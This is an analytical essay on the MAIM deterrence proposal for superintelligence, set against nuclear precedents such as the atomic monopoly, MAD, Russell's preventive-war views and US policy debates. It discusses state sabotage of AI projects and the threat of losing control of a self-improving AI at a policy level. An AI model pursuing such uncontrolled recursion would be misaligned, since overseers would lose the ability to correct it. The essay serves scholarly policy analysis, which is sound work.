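# Mutual assured AI malfunction and its nuclear precedents

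## What the proposal says and which nuclear cases it cites

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between rival states. Under the proposal, any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) will provoke other states to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper on AI and national security. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first.

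Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their strategy has three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes briefly. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain trained models, and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness covers what a state does to benefit from AI, such as making chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces. Deterrence, the part called MAIM, deals with the other great powers and has drawn most of the controversy. The other two parts are fairly conventional policy, and several of MAIM's critics support them.

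### From a dilemma to a threat

The argument starts from what happens if a state succeeds in building superintelligence. Either it keeps control of the system or it loses control.

If the state keeps control of its AI, it has, in effect, an enormous staff of superhuman scientists and engineers, and no rival has anything comparable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, emphasizes how fast such a state could invent and field new weapons more than it does any single weapon. In an interview released as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave examples that affect nuclear forces: AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that missile submarines can no longer hide, AI that locates mobile launchers, and a much better missile shield. A country with all three could threaten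 a nuclear-armed rival without much fear of retaliation. A strategic monopoly is an advantage so large that it subjects even nuclear powers to one state's will.

If the builder loses control of its superintelligence, the system endangers every country, including the builder and its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control is more likely during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

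A rival government does not have to settle the hard technical question of whether anyone can control a superintelligence, because it has reason to fear either outcome. If leaders in Beijing trust American engineers to manage the system, they have reason to fear American dominance, and if they don't, they have reason to fear the system itself. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intentions. Delaney gives a reason in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the MAIM literature. It is hard to think of anything a state could do before becoming dominant that would bind it afterwards, when ordinary international pressure no longer works on it. One conceivable exception is for the United States to train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though Delaney suspects that Washington would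 not want to constrain itself that much.

The dilemma omits a third possibility, that the builder might keep control and still gain only a modest lead. Wildeford and Delaney raised this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, soon after the paper came out. They put China only about six months behind the United States, and pointed out that a rival might steal the finished model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable. If they are right, the threat to a rival comes from the gap between the two countries' AI rather than from the arrival of superintelligence as such. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the gap is important but argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. The rest of the MAIM argument depends on rival governments believing something like this.

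Governments that do believe it, the argument continues, will disable the project rather than wait for the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues describe methods ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres, and they call any such action a maiming attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states could carry one out today. Frontier AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and so hot that developers cannot easily move them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could repair these weaknesses, but the repairs would take time and slow its own progress, which is hard to accept when rivals are racing to build the same technology.

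The last step of the argument is that the threat of sabotage acts as a deterrent. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little to gain from starting it, so it should hold back, and ideally no attack takes place.

The threat is meant to stop any one state from trying to leap ahead of everyone else on its own, not to stop AI development in general. In the interview, Hendrycks expected companies to keep working as fast as they can and countries to keep competing over robots, chips and drones. Hendrycks and Khoja want to hold off destabilising projects only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks also left room for superintelligence to be built later, on more agreeable terms, such as a clear sharing of the benefits.

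### The vocabulary of deterrence

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. The threat of prison deters a burglar by punishment, and a good lock deters him by denial. MAD works by punishment, because the prospect of retaliation makes a first strike suicidal even though retaliating wouldn't save the cities already hit. A maiming attack works mostly by denial, since its direct effect is to keep the racing state from getting superintelligence. The term "deterrence by denial" can apply to either side, which causes some confusion. Wildeford and Delaney use it to mean a country protecting its AI projects so thoroughly that a would-be saboteur gives up.

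A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. The most worrying kind aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. A state has second-strike capability if that retaliation would still be devastating, and MAD requires both sides to have it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, objects that MAIM inverts this logic. He attributes the nuclear peace to guaranteed retaliation, which meant neither side could strike first with impunity, whereas under MAIM the threat to strike first is permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, but they deny that this counts against MAIM.

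In the stricter usage, a preemptive attack forestalls a blow that the attacker believes to be imminent, as when one air force bombs another whose planes are fuelling on the runway. A preventive attack stops a rival from becoming dangerous later. By that standard, sabotaging an unfinished AI project is preventive, and the original paper uses that word. Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which most strategists would also class as preventive. The choice matters because governments generally find it easier to justify forestalling an imminent blow than attacking a rival over what it may become. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that preemption applies because they expect states to regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But this argument depends on governments seeing the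 threat that way while the superintelligence is still being built.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present their approach, which they name the Multipolar Strategy, as an alternative to three others.

"Superintelligence Strategy" quickly dismisses the option of leaving AI development unrestricted. It says this is no basis for national security because it provides no way to deal with terrorists who have access to dangerous models or with a rival's bid for dominance.

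Another option is a voluntary moratorium, in which developers or states agree to stop before some dangerous threshold. But a state that cannot verify that its rivals have stopped has good reason to suspect they haven't, and to continue itself. MAIM overlaps with this option. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would never accept a halt without some means of detecting and defeating violations, and that deterrence provides that means. In Delaney's sketch of how MAIM might succeed, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown, which is also a moratorium but backed by the threat of sabotage.

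The remaining option is monopoly, in which a state leads a "Manhattan Project", named after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, to reach superintelligence first and then dictate terms. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks objected that the American lead over China had shrunk too far to count on, and that nobody could keep such a project secret. Satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. Rivals would recognise the project's purpose and respond with hostile countermeasures.

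The case against seeking an AI monopoly and the case for MAIM both depend on the claim that rivals would sabotage the attempt. If they wouldn't, the main objection to trying disappears. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questions this claim in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. A government needs great conviction to risk a war over a technology that does not yet exist, and Mowshowitz finds it far from obvious that China or anyone else would have that conviction in time. Mowshowitz does not conclude that racing is wise, only that *Superintelligence Strategy* is too confident about how rivals would react to it.

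### Forecast and recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default situation, or nearly so, because large AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have strong reasons to exploit that vulnerability. They also argue that states should preserve this situation and make it more stable by communicating their responses clearly, locating data centres far from cities and being more open about what happens inside them.

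Either claim could be true without the other. Mutual sabotage might be where the world is heading and still be a disaster that governments should work to avoid, or it might be a sensible arrangement that will never come about unless somebody builds it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was making, and assessed only the descriptive one. A reply posted beneath their essay conceded that the paper could have been clearer. In its account, the descriptive claim is that AI development currently has features that make deterrence possible, above all its dependence on a few huge, visible facilities. The prescriptive claim is that states should try to keep projects mutually vulnerable even as those features change.

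Some of the confusion comes from the word "default". Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was discussing anything like this yet. So the vulnerability may already exist, but the shared understanding that would turn it into deterrence does not. Zvi considers that understanding essential to MAIM, as it was to MAD. Each major power has to believe that some other power takes superintelligence seriously, that it will act to stop an attempt, and that its action will either succeed or lead to total war.

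By September 2025 the claim had shifted somewhat. Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which their recommended measures would convert into a more stable deterrence. They also wrote that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and no cooperative measures are in place. In this version, governments have to construct deterrence, and sabotage follows if they do nothing. This seems easier to defend than the claim that a deterrence regime already exists, but it makes the argument depend far more on the measures.

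Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the forecast is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before: about 70 per cent that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence, about 60 per cent that China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and about 60 per cent that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The result is roughly 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement. Because the second one counts only actual attacks, the estimate suits a world where sabotage occurs better than one where the threat alone deters from the start.

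Delaney offers no comparable number for the normative claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Delaney says that whether MAIM is preferable to an unopposed American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with a future dominated by the United States.

The paper denies in an appendix that it is calling for attacks, but the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety presents it as a call to action and urges policymakers to put the strategy into practice. These positions are only just compatible. Hendrycks has recommended that the United States improve its spying on foreign AI projects and develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants that serve them, to make the threat credible without resorting to missiles. A government that followed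 this advice would have prepared for attacks and let its rivals know, without having attacked anyone.

### The nuclear precedents

Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD a "pedagogical parallel" and say that their case rests on the particular features of AI. Hendrycks had said much the same about the acronym in March. This disclaimer applies to the general resemblance between MAIM and MAD, but less to the individual nuclear cases in the paper. Some of those cases support the forecast, as evidence of how states behave when a rival approaches a decisive weapon. Others support the recommendation because they are arrangements from the Cold War and its aftermath that the authors would like governments to copy.

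| Nuclear case | What it was | Its job in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly giving way to MAD | The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949; mutual vulnerability came later | To show that a pursuit of monopoly ends in deterrence |
| Bertrand Russell and preventive war | In the late 1940s the British philosopher favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb | To show that even a thinker known for pacifism could see a case for preventive force |
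| US plans against China's bomb | In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme | To show that governments contemplate striking a rival's project before it succeeds |
| Stuxnet | A computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant | To show that covert sabotage of a guarded project is possible |
| The escalation ladder | Cold War strategists ranked hostile acts in order of severity | A model for graduated sabotage that rivals can interpret |
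| The 1972 ABM Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles | A model for keeping AI projects vulnerable by agreement |
| Missile silos far from cities | Planners put silos in thinly populated areas | A model for remote data centres, so that an attack on one endangers fewer people |
| Open Skies | A 1992 treaty allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory | A model for openness about AI projects |

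The paper also mentions the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control.

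## From atomic monopoly to mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on deterrence with a short history of the nuclear age. In their account, one nation at first sought a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but this pursuit eventually gave way to mutual assured destruction (MAD). As arsenals matured and nobody could deny the capacity for mutual destruction, nations came to accept that "any bold attempt to dominate all opposition risked drawing a preemptive strike". Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to follow a similar course, with sabotage in place of the preemptive strike.

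The sequence in this history is broadly right. An American monopoly came first and mutual vulnerability came later, though only about fourteen years after the monopoly ended. The historical evidence for its claim about cause is much weaker.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States began the Manhattan Project during the Second World War because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, not because it wanted a monopoly. "Pursuit of monopoly" better describes its policy after the war. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing weapons information with any other country, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, proposed the same year, the United States would give up its weapons, but only after a system of international control had begun to work.

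The US arsenal was tiny during the atomic monopoly. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count and combined yield in megatons (one megaton equals the force of a million tons of TNT). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a compendium of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers for the same years.

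| Year | US weapons, official count | Total yield (megatons) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official figures are probably more reliable because they come from the government's own records, but both series show a small arsenal that did not begin to grow quickly until 1948. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs, each about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. They could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, but they did not amount to a strategic monopoly. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only nuclear power, Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

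The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb, years before most American analysts expected one. The American lead in thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bombs was shorter. These bombs use a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The United States tested its first in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its yield from fusion on 12 August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955.

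### How the monopoly ended

Soviet intelligence had followed the American project for years. Stalin reportedly knew of it long before Harry Truman, who learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. The most valuable agent was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. At least three other people there spied for Moscow. Historians identified the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

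Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet bomb project, could not tell his colleagues that much of his guidance came from spies. Instead, he presented the stolen findings in meetings and seminars as promising ideas of his own, and his colleagues then did the research for themselves, according to an account of the historian David Holloway's research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

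In the summer of 1945, when the Americans were about to test a bomb in the New Mexico desert, Stalin and his circle were well informed about the project but felt little urgency to build their own. One KGB officer said this was because Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, doubted his own sources. Hiroshima changed their minds, and Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme in which Kurchatov could have anything he asked for, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

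The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one, as Pyvovarov recounts in *The first nuclear bomb of the USSR was a copy*. Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years, a range that MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* attributes to historians. Without spies, Soviet scientists and industry would still have ended the American monopoly, probably in the early 1950s.

### What MAIM would have predicted

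MAIM's logic gives a fairly definite prediction for these years. A government that learns of a rival's bid for a decisive weapon, and can reach the project, should disable it before completion or threaten to do so. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project and had agents inside its laboratory, well-placed insiders like those Hendrycks and colleagues imagine tampering with AI training. The project also depended on a few enormous plants, chiefly the uranium works at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, much as frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres. Yet there is no known Soviet operation to damage any of these plants. Instead, the agents copied secrets, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

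During the war, the United States was an ally sending the Soviet Union trucks, food and aircraft, and Soviet leaders did not yet think the bomb was urgent. That seems enough to explain why they did not try to stop the American project. Zvi's condition for MAIM, that some rival takes the technology seriously in time, was not met.

That condition did hold after Hiroshima, so the forecast should do best in this period. But by then the United States already had the bomb. Wrecking Hanford would have slowed the growth of a small stockpile without eliminating the existing bombs or the knowledge of how to make more. It might also have exposed the Soviet agents, and it would have risked war with a country that had just used two atomic bombs, when the Soviet Union had none and could hardly reach American cities by air. We can only infer how much each of these considerations mattered to Stalin, but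 together they make sabotage look like a poor option.

Timing is a problem for MAIM, because a sceptical government may be convinced only when it sees the weapon work, and by then it is too late to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that governments today can watch AI improve in public, and that a superintelligence would be far more dangerous to them than 13 bombs were to Stalin. Stalin could live with an American monopoly for the four years Soviet scientists needed to catch up, but a state watching a rival's intelligence recursion might not expect to have that long.

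I think that answer is reasonable as an argument about AI, but it depends on setting the nuclear case aside. In the nuclear precedent, the monopoly ended because a rival with a strong motive and inside access chose to catch up.

### Whether theft counts as sabotage

The reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay also suggests a way to bring the case back within MAIM. Its writer says that stealing a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, is arguably a type of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. This has some basis in the original paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which places stolen weights on the same rung of its sample escalation ladder as covert attacks that degrade training. On this reading, Fuchs's spying for Moscow was a kind of maiming attack on the American monopoly.

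Theft and sabotage both narrow the gap, but sabotage reduces the amount of dangerous technology by removing an advanced project, while theft increases it by giving the thief one as well. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that MAIM will postpone superintelligence and prevent many of the ways people could lose control of it, and theft would do neither. An arms race followed the Soviet test in 1949. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within months, and the American stockpile grew from 170 weapons in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960.

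The leader might still decide against seeking a monopoly if it expects theft to erase its advantage almost immediately. Stolen model weights would erase a lead faster than stolen bomb designs did. Even with Fuchs's information, Soviet engineers needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a thief could run a stolen model as soon as it had enough suitable chips. But a thief with fewer chips than the leader could run fewer copies, and during rapid recursive self-improvement the stolen model would soon be out of date. There is also little evidence from the 1940s that the prospect of theft deters anyone. American officials responded to the danger of espionage with guards and secrecy, and kept building the bomb.

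### When the Soviet Union could strike back

The 1949 test did not give the Soviet Union a second-strike capability, which took much longer to build.

American officials followed the shift toward mutual assured destruction through the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret body that estimated the results of a nuclear war for the president. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the declassified summaries. In 1957 the analysts estimated that a surprise Soviet first strike in 1960 could kill as many as 85 million Americans, but that the American bombers that got away in time would leave the Soviet Union unable to deliver any further nuclear attack on the United States.

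As late as 1962, the analysts found that a preemptive attack by either side would leave the balance in favour of the United States. Some officials took an American first strike seriously. During the Berlin crisis, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor, urged the government to be ready to attack Soviet long-range forces first.

The 1963 study, by contrast, found that in hypothetical wars set between 1964 and 1968, neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States struck first. After a briefing on 12 September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the superpowers had reached a "nuclear stalemate". A Pentagon study of December 1960, summarised by the State Department's Office of the Historian, had predicted that each side would be able to maintain a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise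 without a major technological breakthrough. MAIM is largely a response to the fear that superintelligence will be that breakthrough.

So 1963 is a fair date for the start of mutual vulnerability, at least as American officials saw it, but this does not mean that the Soviet force was secure. In *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a US Department of Defense memorandum of December 1964, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara noted that nearly all Soviet missile submarines carried weapons with a range of only 350 nautical miles and had to surface to fire them. Even so, he thought that Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarines could each severely damage the United States on their own.

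The stalemate made preemption less attractive because an attacker had to fear retaliation from its rival's surviving arsenal. Kennedy concluded from the 1963 briefing that striking first no longer gave the United States an advantage. The paper's account is nearly the reverse, that as arsenals matured, states learned to expect a preemptive strike if they tried to seize dominance.

The American war plan still included an option to strike first on warning of an imminent Soviet attack, and American intelligence in the early 1960s judged that striking first had enormous advantages under Soviet military doctrine. But these were plans for a war that seemed about to start, rather than threats against a rival for building better weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes closest to the paper's pattern. The Soviet Union tried to improve its position by secretly putting missiles in Cuba, Kennedy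 considered bombing them, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew them. But Kennedy objected to the missiles being in Cuba, and he did not threaten to bomb those that the Soviet Union was building at home.

### Assured destruction and the name MAD

If nobody could win a nuclear war, McNamara needed another way to decide how many weapons to buy. The Air Force wanted a force that could destroy Soviet weapons, and its commanders asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara's answer was a standard called assured destruction, which his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) defines as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike.

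He also put numbers on "unacceptable". In the December 1964 memorandum he admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack. He thought it reasonable to assume that losing 25 per cent of its population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. He later lowered the standard to between 20 and 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry.

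The later percentages are close to the level of damage beyond which additional warheads would add little. McNamara's staff calculated, in figures the Office of the Historian reproduces, that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet citizens (15 per cent of the population) and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise those figures only to 21 and 72 per cent, and each warhead after that would add even less.

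The precision was partly for show. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, later called assured destruction a "white lie" and said its main purpose was to fend off the Air Force. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, not because he could show that the country needed them (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). In 1967 American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, far more than the staff's calculations required.

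McNamara's standard described what the United States needed to be able to do to others. It became mutual because he did not think the United States could stop the Soviet Union from meeting it too. In the 1964 memorandum, he reasoned that if the United States tried to protect 80 per cent or more of its people, the Soviet Union could offset the protection by adding missiles, for substantially less than the protection cost.

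The strategist Donald Brennan, of the Hudson Institute, objected to this. In a 1969 *New York Times* article, he added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to mock the idea with the acronym MAD (*In the Shadow of MAD*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001). Brennan granted that technology and politics might make the condition inevitable for a time, but thought that the United States should look for a way out. MAIM therefore echoes a name coined to attack the idea that states should preserve mutual vulnerability, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend they do for AI.

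They also write that MAD "once restrained the nuclear arms race". If it did, it did so late and mostly by limiting the number of American weapons. McNamara's standard helped to hold the Minuteman force to a tenth of what the Air Force had asked for. The US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the peak of the American stockpile at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the number had fallen to 22,217 by 1989. But the Soviet stockpile kept growing into the 1980s, and both countries went on to build more accurate missiles that carried several warheads each.

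### Whether the superpowers accepted MAD

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic argument that superiority had become useless. Under MAD, additional weapons do not change how a war would end, so they should not decide who backs down in a crisis either. Jervis saw MAD as a fact, whether or not either government liked it or wrote it into doctrine. He knew that American planners kept looking for an advantage, but thought they were making a mistake.

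Norris (2013) reaches a similar view in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The United States repeatedly sought security through better technology, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union eventually matched each advance, so the Americans could not sustain or exploit their superiority.

Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he did not think the military had ever espoused MAD. "Our philosophy has always been counterforce," he said. Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities and factories, in the hope of limiting the damage those weapons can do. In 1974 the United States adopted plans that put more emphasis on missile silos and other military targets, and in 1980 President Carter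 approved a directive that went further.

Some historians and political scientists now treat this search for advantage as central to the Cold War. Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the 1970s did not trust the stalemate to last. In his account, they kept competing and even used arms control to steer the rivalry towards technologies in which the United States was stronger. In the article *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Austin Long presented evidence that Soviet leaders late in the Cold War doubted their ability to retaliate.

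Keir Lieber and Daryl Press question whether mutual assured destruction is a permanent condition. In *The End of MAD?* (2006) they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's nuclear forces, which had shrunk and decayed since the Soviet collapse. They concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) they argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors are making it more difficult to protect weapons by hardening or hiding them.

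The two camps are partly answering different questions. Green's evidence about what governments wanted and feared is hard to reconcile with the idea that they accepted MAD as a settled arrangement. But Jervis's argument requires only that they could not escape it, and on that point his position holds up better for the Cold War. Neither superpower ever trusted its advantage enough to attack. Lieber and Press's result assumes a surprise attack on a weakened Russia, and a president would have to risk several cities on the model being right. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, raised a different worry about the stalemate when he heard the 1963 briefing. He argued that if each side felt sure the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far.

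None of this fits the premise that states learned to expect a preemptive strike if they tried to dominate. The United States spent decades seeking an advantage over Soviet nuclear forces, and Moscow responded by building more missiles and putting some of them on mobile launchers. If Green is right, governments in a MAIM standoff would also keep trying to escape it by hiding their AI projects or making them harder to damage.

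The same research does make the fear MAIM starts from more plausible. If ordinary improvements in sensors and accuracy can threaten a nuclear deterrent, a government has reason to worry about what a rival's superintelligence could do to its own submarines and mobile launchers.

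## Preventive war considered and rejected

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of what a rival may become can drive a state to attack it, and they give two examples from the nuclear age. They write that Bertrand Russell, normally a "staunch pacifist", wanted to use "preventive nuclear strikes" to keep the Soviet Union from growing stronger, and that American officials seriously considered disabling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They conclude that some leaders who face an AI-enabled strategic monopoly may also turn to preventive action.

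Cases of people contemplating an attack are enough to support this modest conclusion. But "Superintelligence Strategy" goes further in its chapter on deterrence and predicts that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". The fact that neither attack took place matters for that prediction. Russell had no power to order an attack, and the American government had that power but let China test its bomb.

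### What Russell proposed

Russell opposed the First World War but supported the Second, so calling him a "staunch pacifist" is misleading. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls his position non-absolute pacifism, the view that nearly all wars are evil but a few are justified. After 1945 Russell wanted a world government with armed forces strong enough to stop any country from making war, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. While only the United States had the bomb, he thought the West could threaten war to make Stalin accept international control of atomic energy.

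Russell's statements varied a good deal over three years. The table draws on Blitz and on Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite.

| Date | Occasion | What Russell said | Did he expect Moscow to yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter to Gamel Brenan | Only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Not discussed |
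| October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | If the Soviet Union refused to join a world confederation after time to reflect, war would be justified | He did not say |
| November 1945 | Speech in the House of Lords | The West should put the case for international control to Moscow, with no threat | Yes |
| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | The West should tell Russia to join an alliance on its terms or face war | Probably |
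| March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | The West should make the threat | He ventured no opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | "Communism must be wiped out", and war would be worth its price | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | The West should strengthen its alliance; if Soviet aggression continued, war before Russia had the bomb would be better than war after | He hoped that Western strength would deter Moscow |

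Perkins distinguishes calling for an attack from calling for one only if the Soviet government rejects an ultimatum. He also asks whether Russell expected the ultimatum to work, since a person who expects a threat to succeed is not trying to start a war. He concludes that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured a threat that he thought would succeed. In 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, Russell became more doubtful and mostly stopped recommending an ultimatum. Perkins finds him recommending the threat while expecting war only in the letter to Marseille, a psychiatrist in California. He finds no statement by Russell calling for an immediate, unconditional attack.

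The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought this let Russell off too lightly. He argued that if an ultimatum demands that a country give up its sovereignty, the condition barely matters, because the country will refuse. Perkins answers that Russell asked the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and would have let it remain socialist. That was still a great deal to ask of Stalin. Russell also wrote in the *Cavalcade* article that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find", which suggests he did not think war was a remote possibility.

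Press reports of the Westminster School talk said Russell had called for war. He wrote to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war, only a readiness to use force if necessary. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* recounts that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, still voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war". In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille then published the 1948 letter. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had wanted to press the Russians into accepting the Baruch Plan, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

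In his autobiography, Russell claimed that he had made the suggestion casually in 1948 and soon forgotten it. This cannot be right, because he made it publicly several times before 1948 and described it in print again in 1951. His biographer Ronald Clark suspected a cover-up. Perkins thinks Russell wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, and Blitz thinks years of criticism had worn him down until he accepted his critics' muddled version of his views.

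The sentence by Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore inaccurate, and the article they cite for it argues against their reading. Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war, and going to war if the threat failed, to bring the bomb under international control. The phrase "preventive nuclear strikes" best fits the Marseille letter, but even there Russell proposed strikes only after a Soviet refusal.

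Russell's actual proposal is closer to MAIM than the inaccurate account of it is. He wanted to use the threat of war to obtain inspections of atomic plants, much as Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections of one another's AI projects. His plan depended on the West acting before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and no Western government tried it.

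### The American debate over the Soviet Union

Some American officials wanted to attack, or at least to keep the option open. Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before that country became a threat. John von Neumann, the mathematician and military adviser, reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

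The argument became public in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later, newspapers quoted General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, as saying that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week if given the order. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. On 1 September Truman told the country in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

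The government had considered the question in secret that spring. NSC 68, a review of American strategy that Paul Nitze's planning staff at the State Department completed in April 1950, treats preventive war as one of four possible courses and rejects it, partly on moral grounds. In a passage that Blitz reproduces, the planners wrote that Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". They also expected an atomic attack to do enormous damage without forcing a Soviet surrender, and thought that the Red Army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They did, however, want American forces ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way, which in the stricter usage is preemption rather than preventive war.

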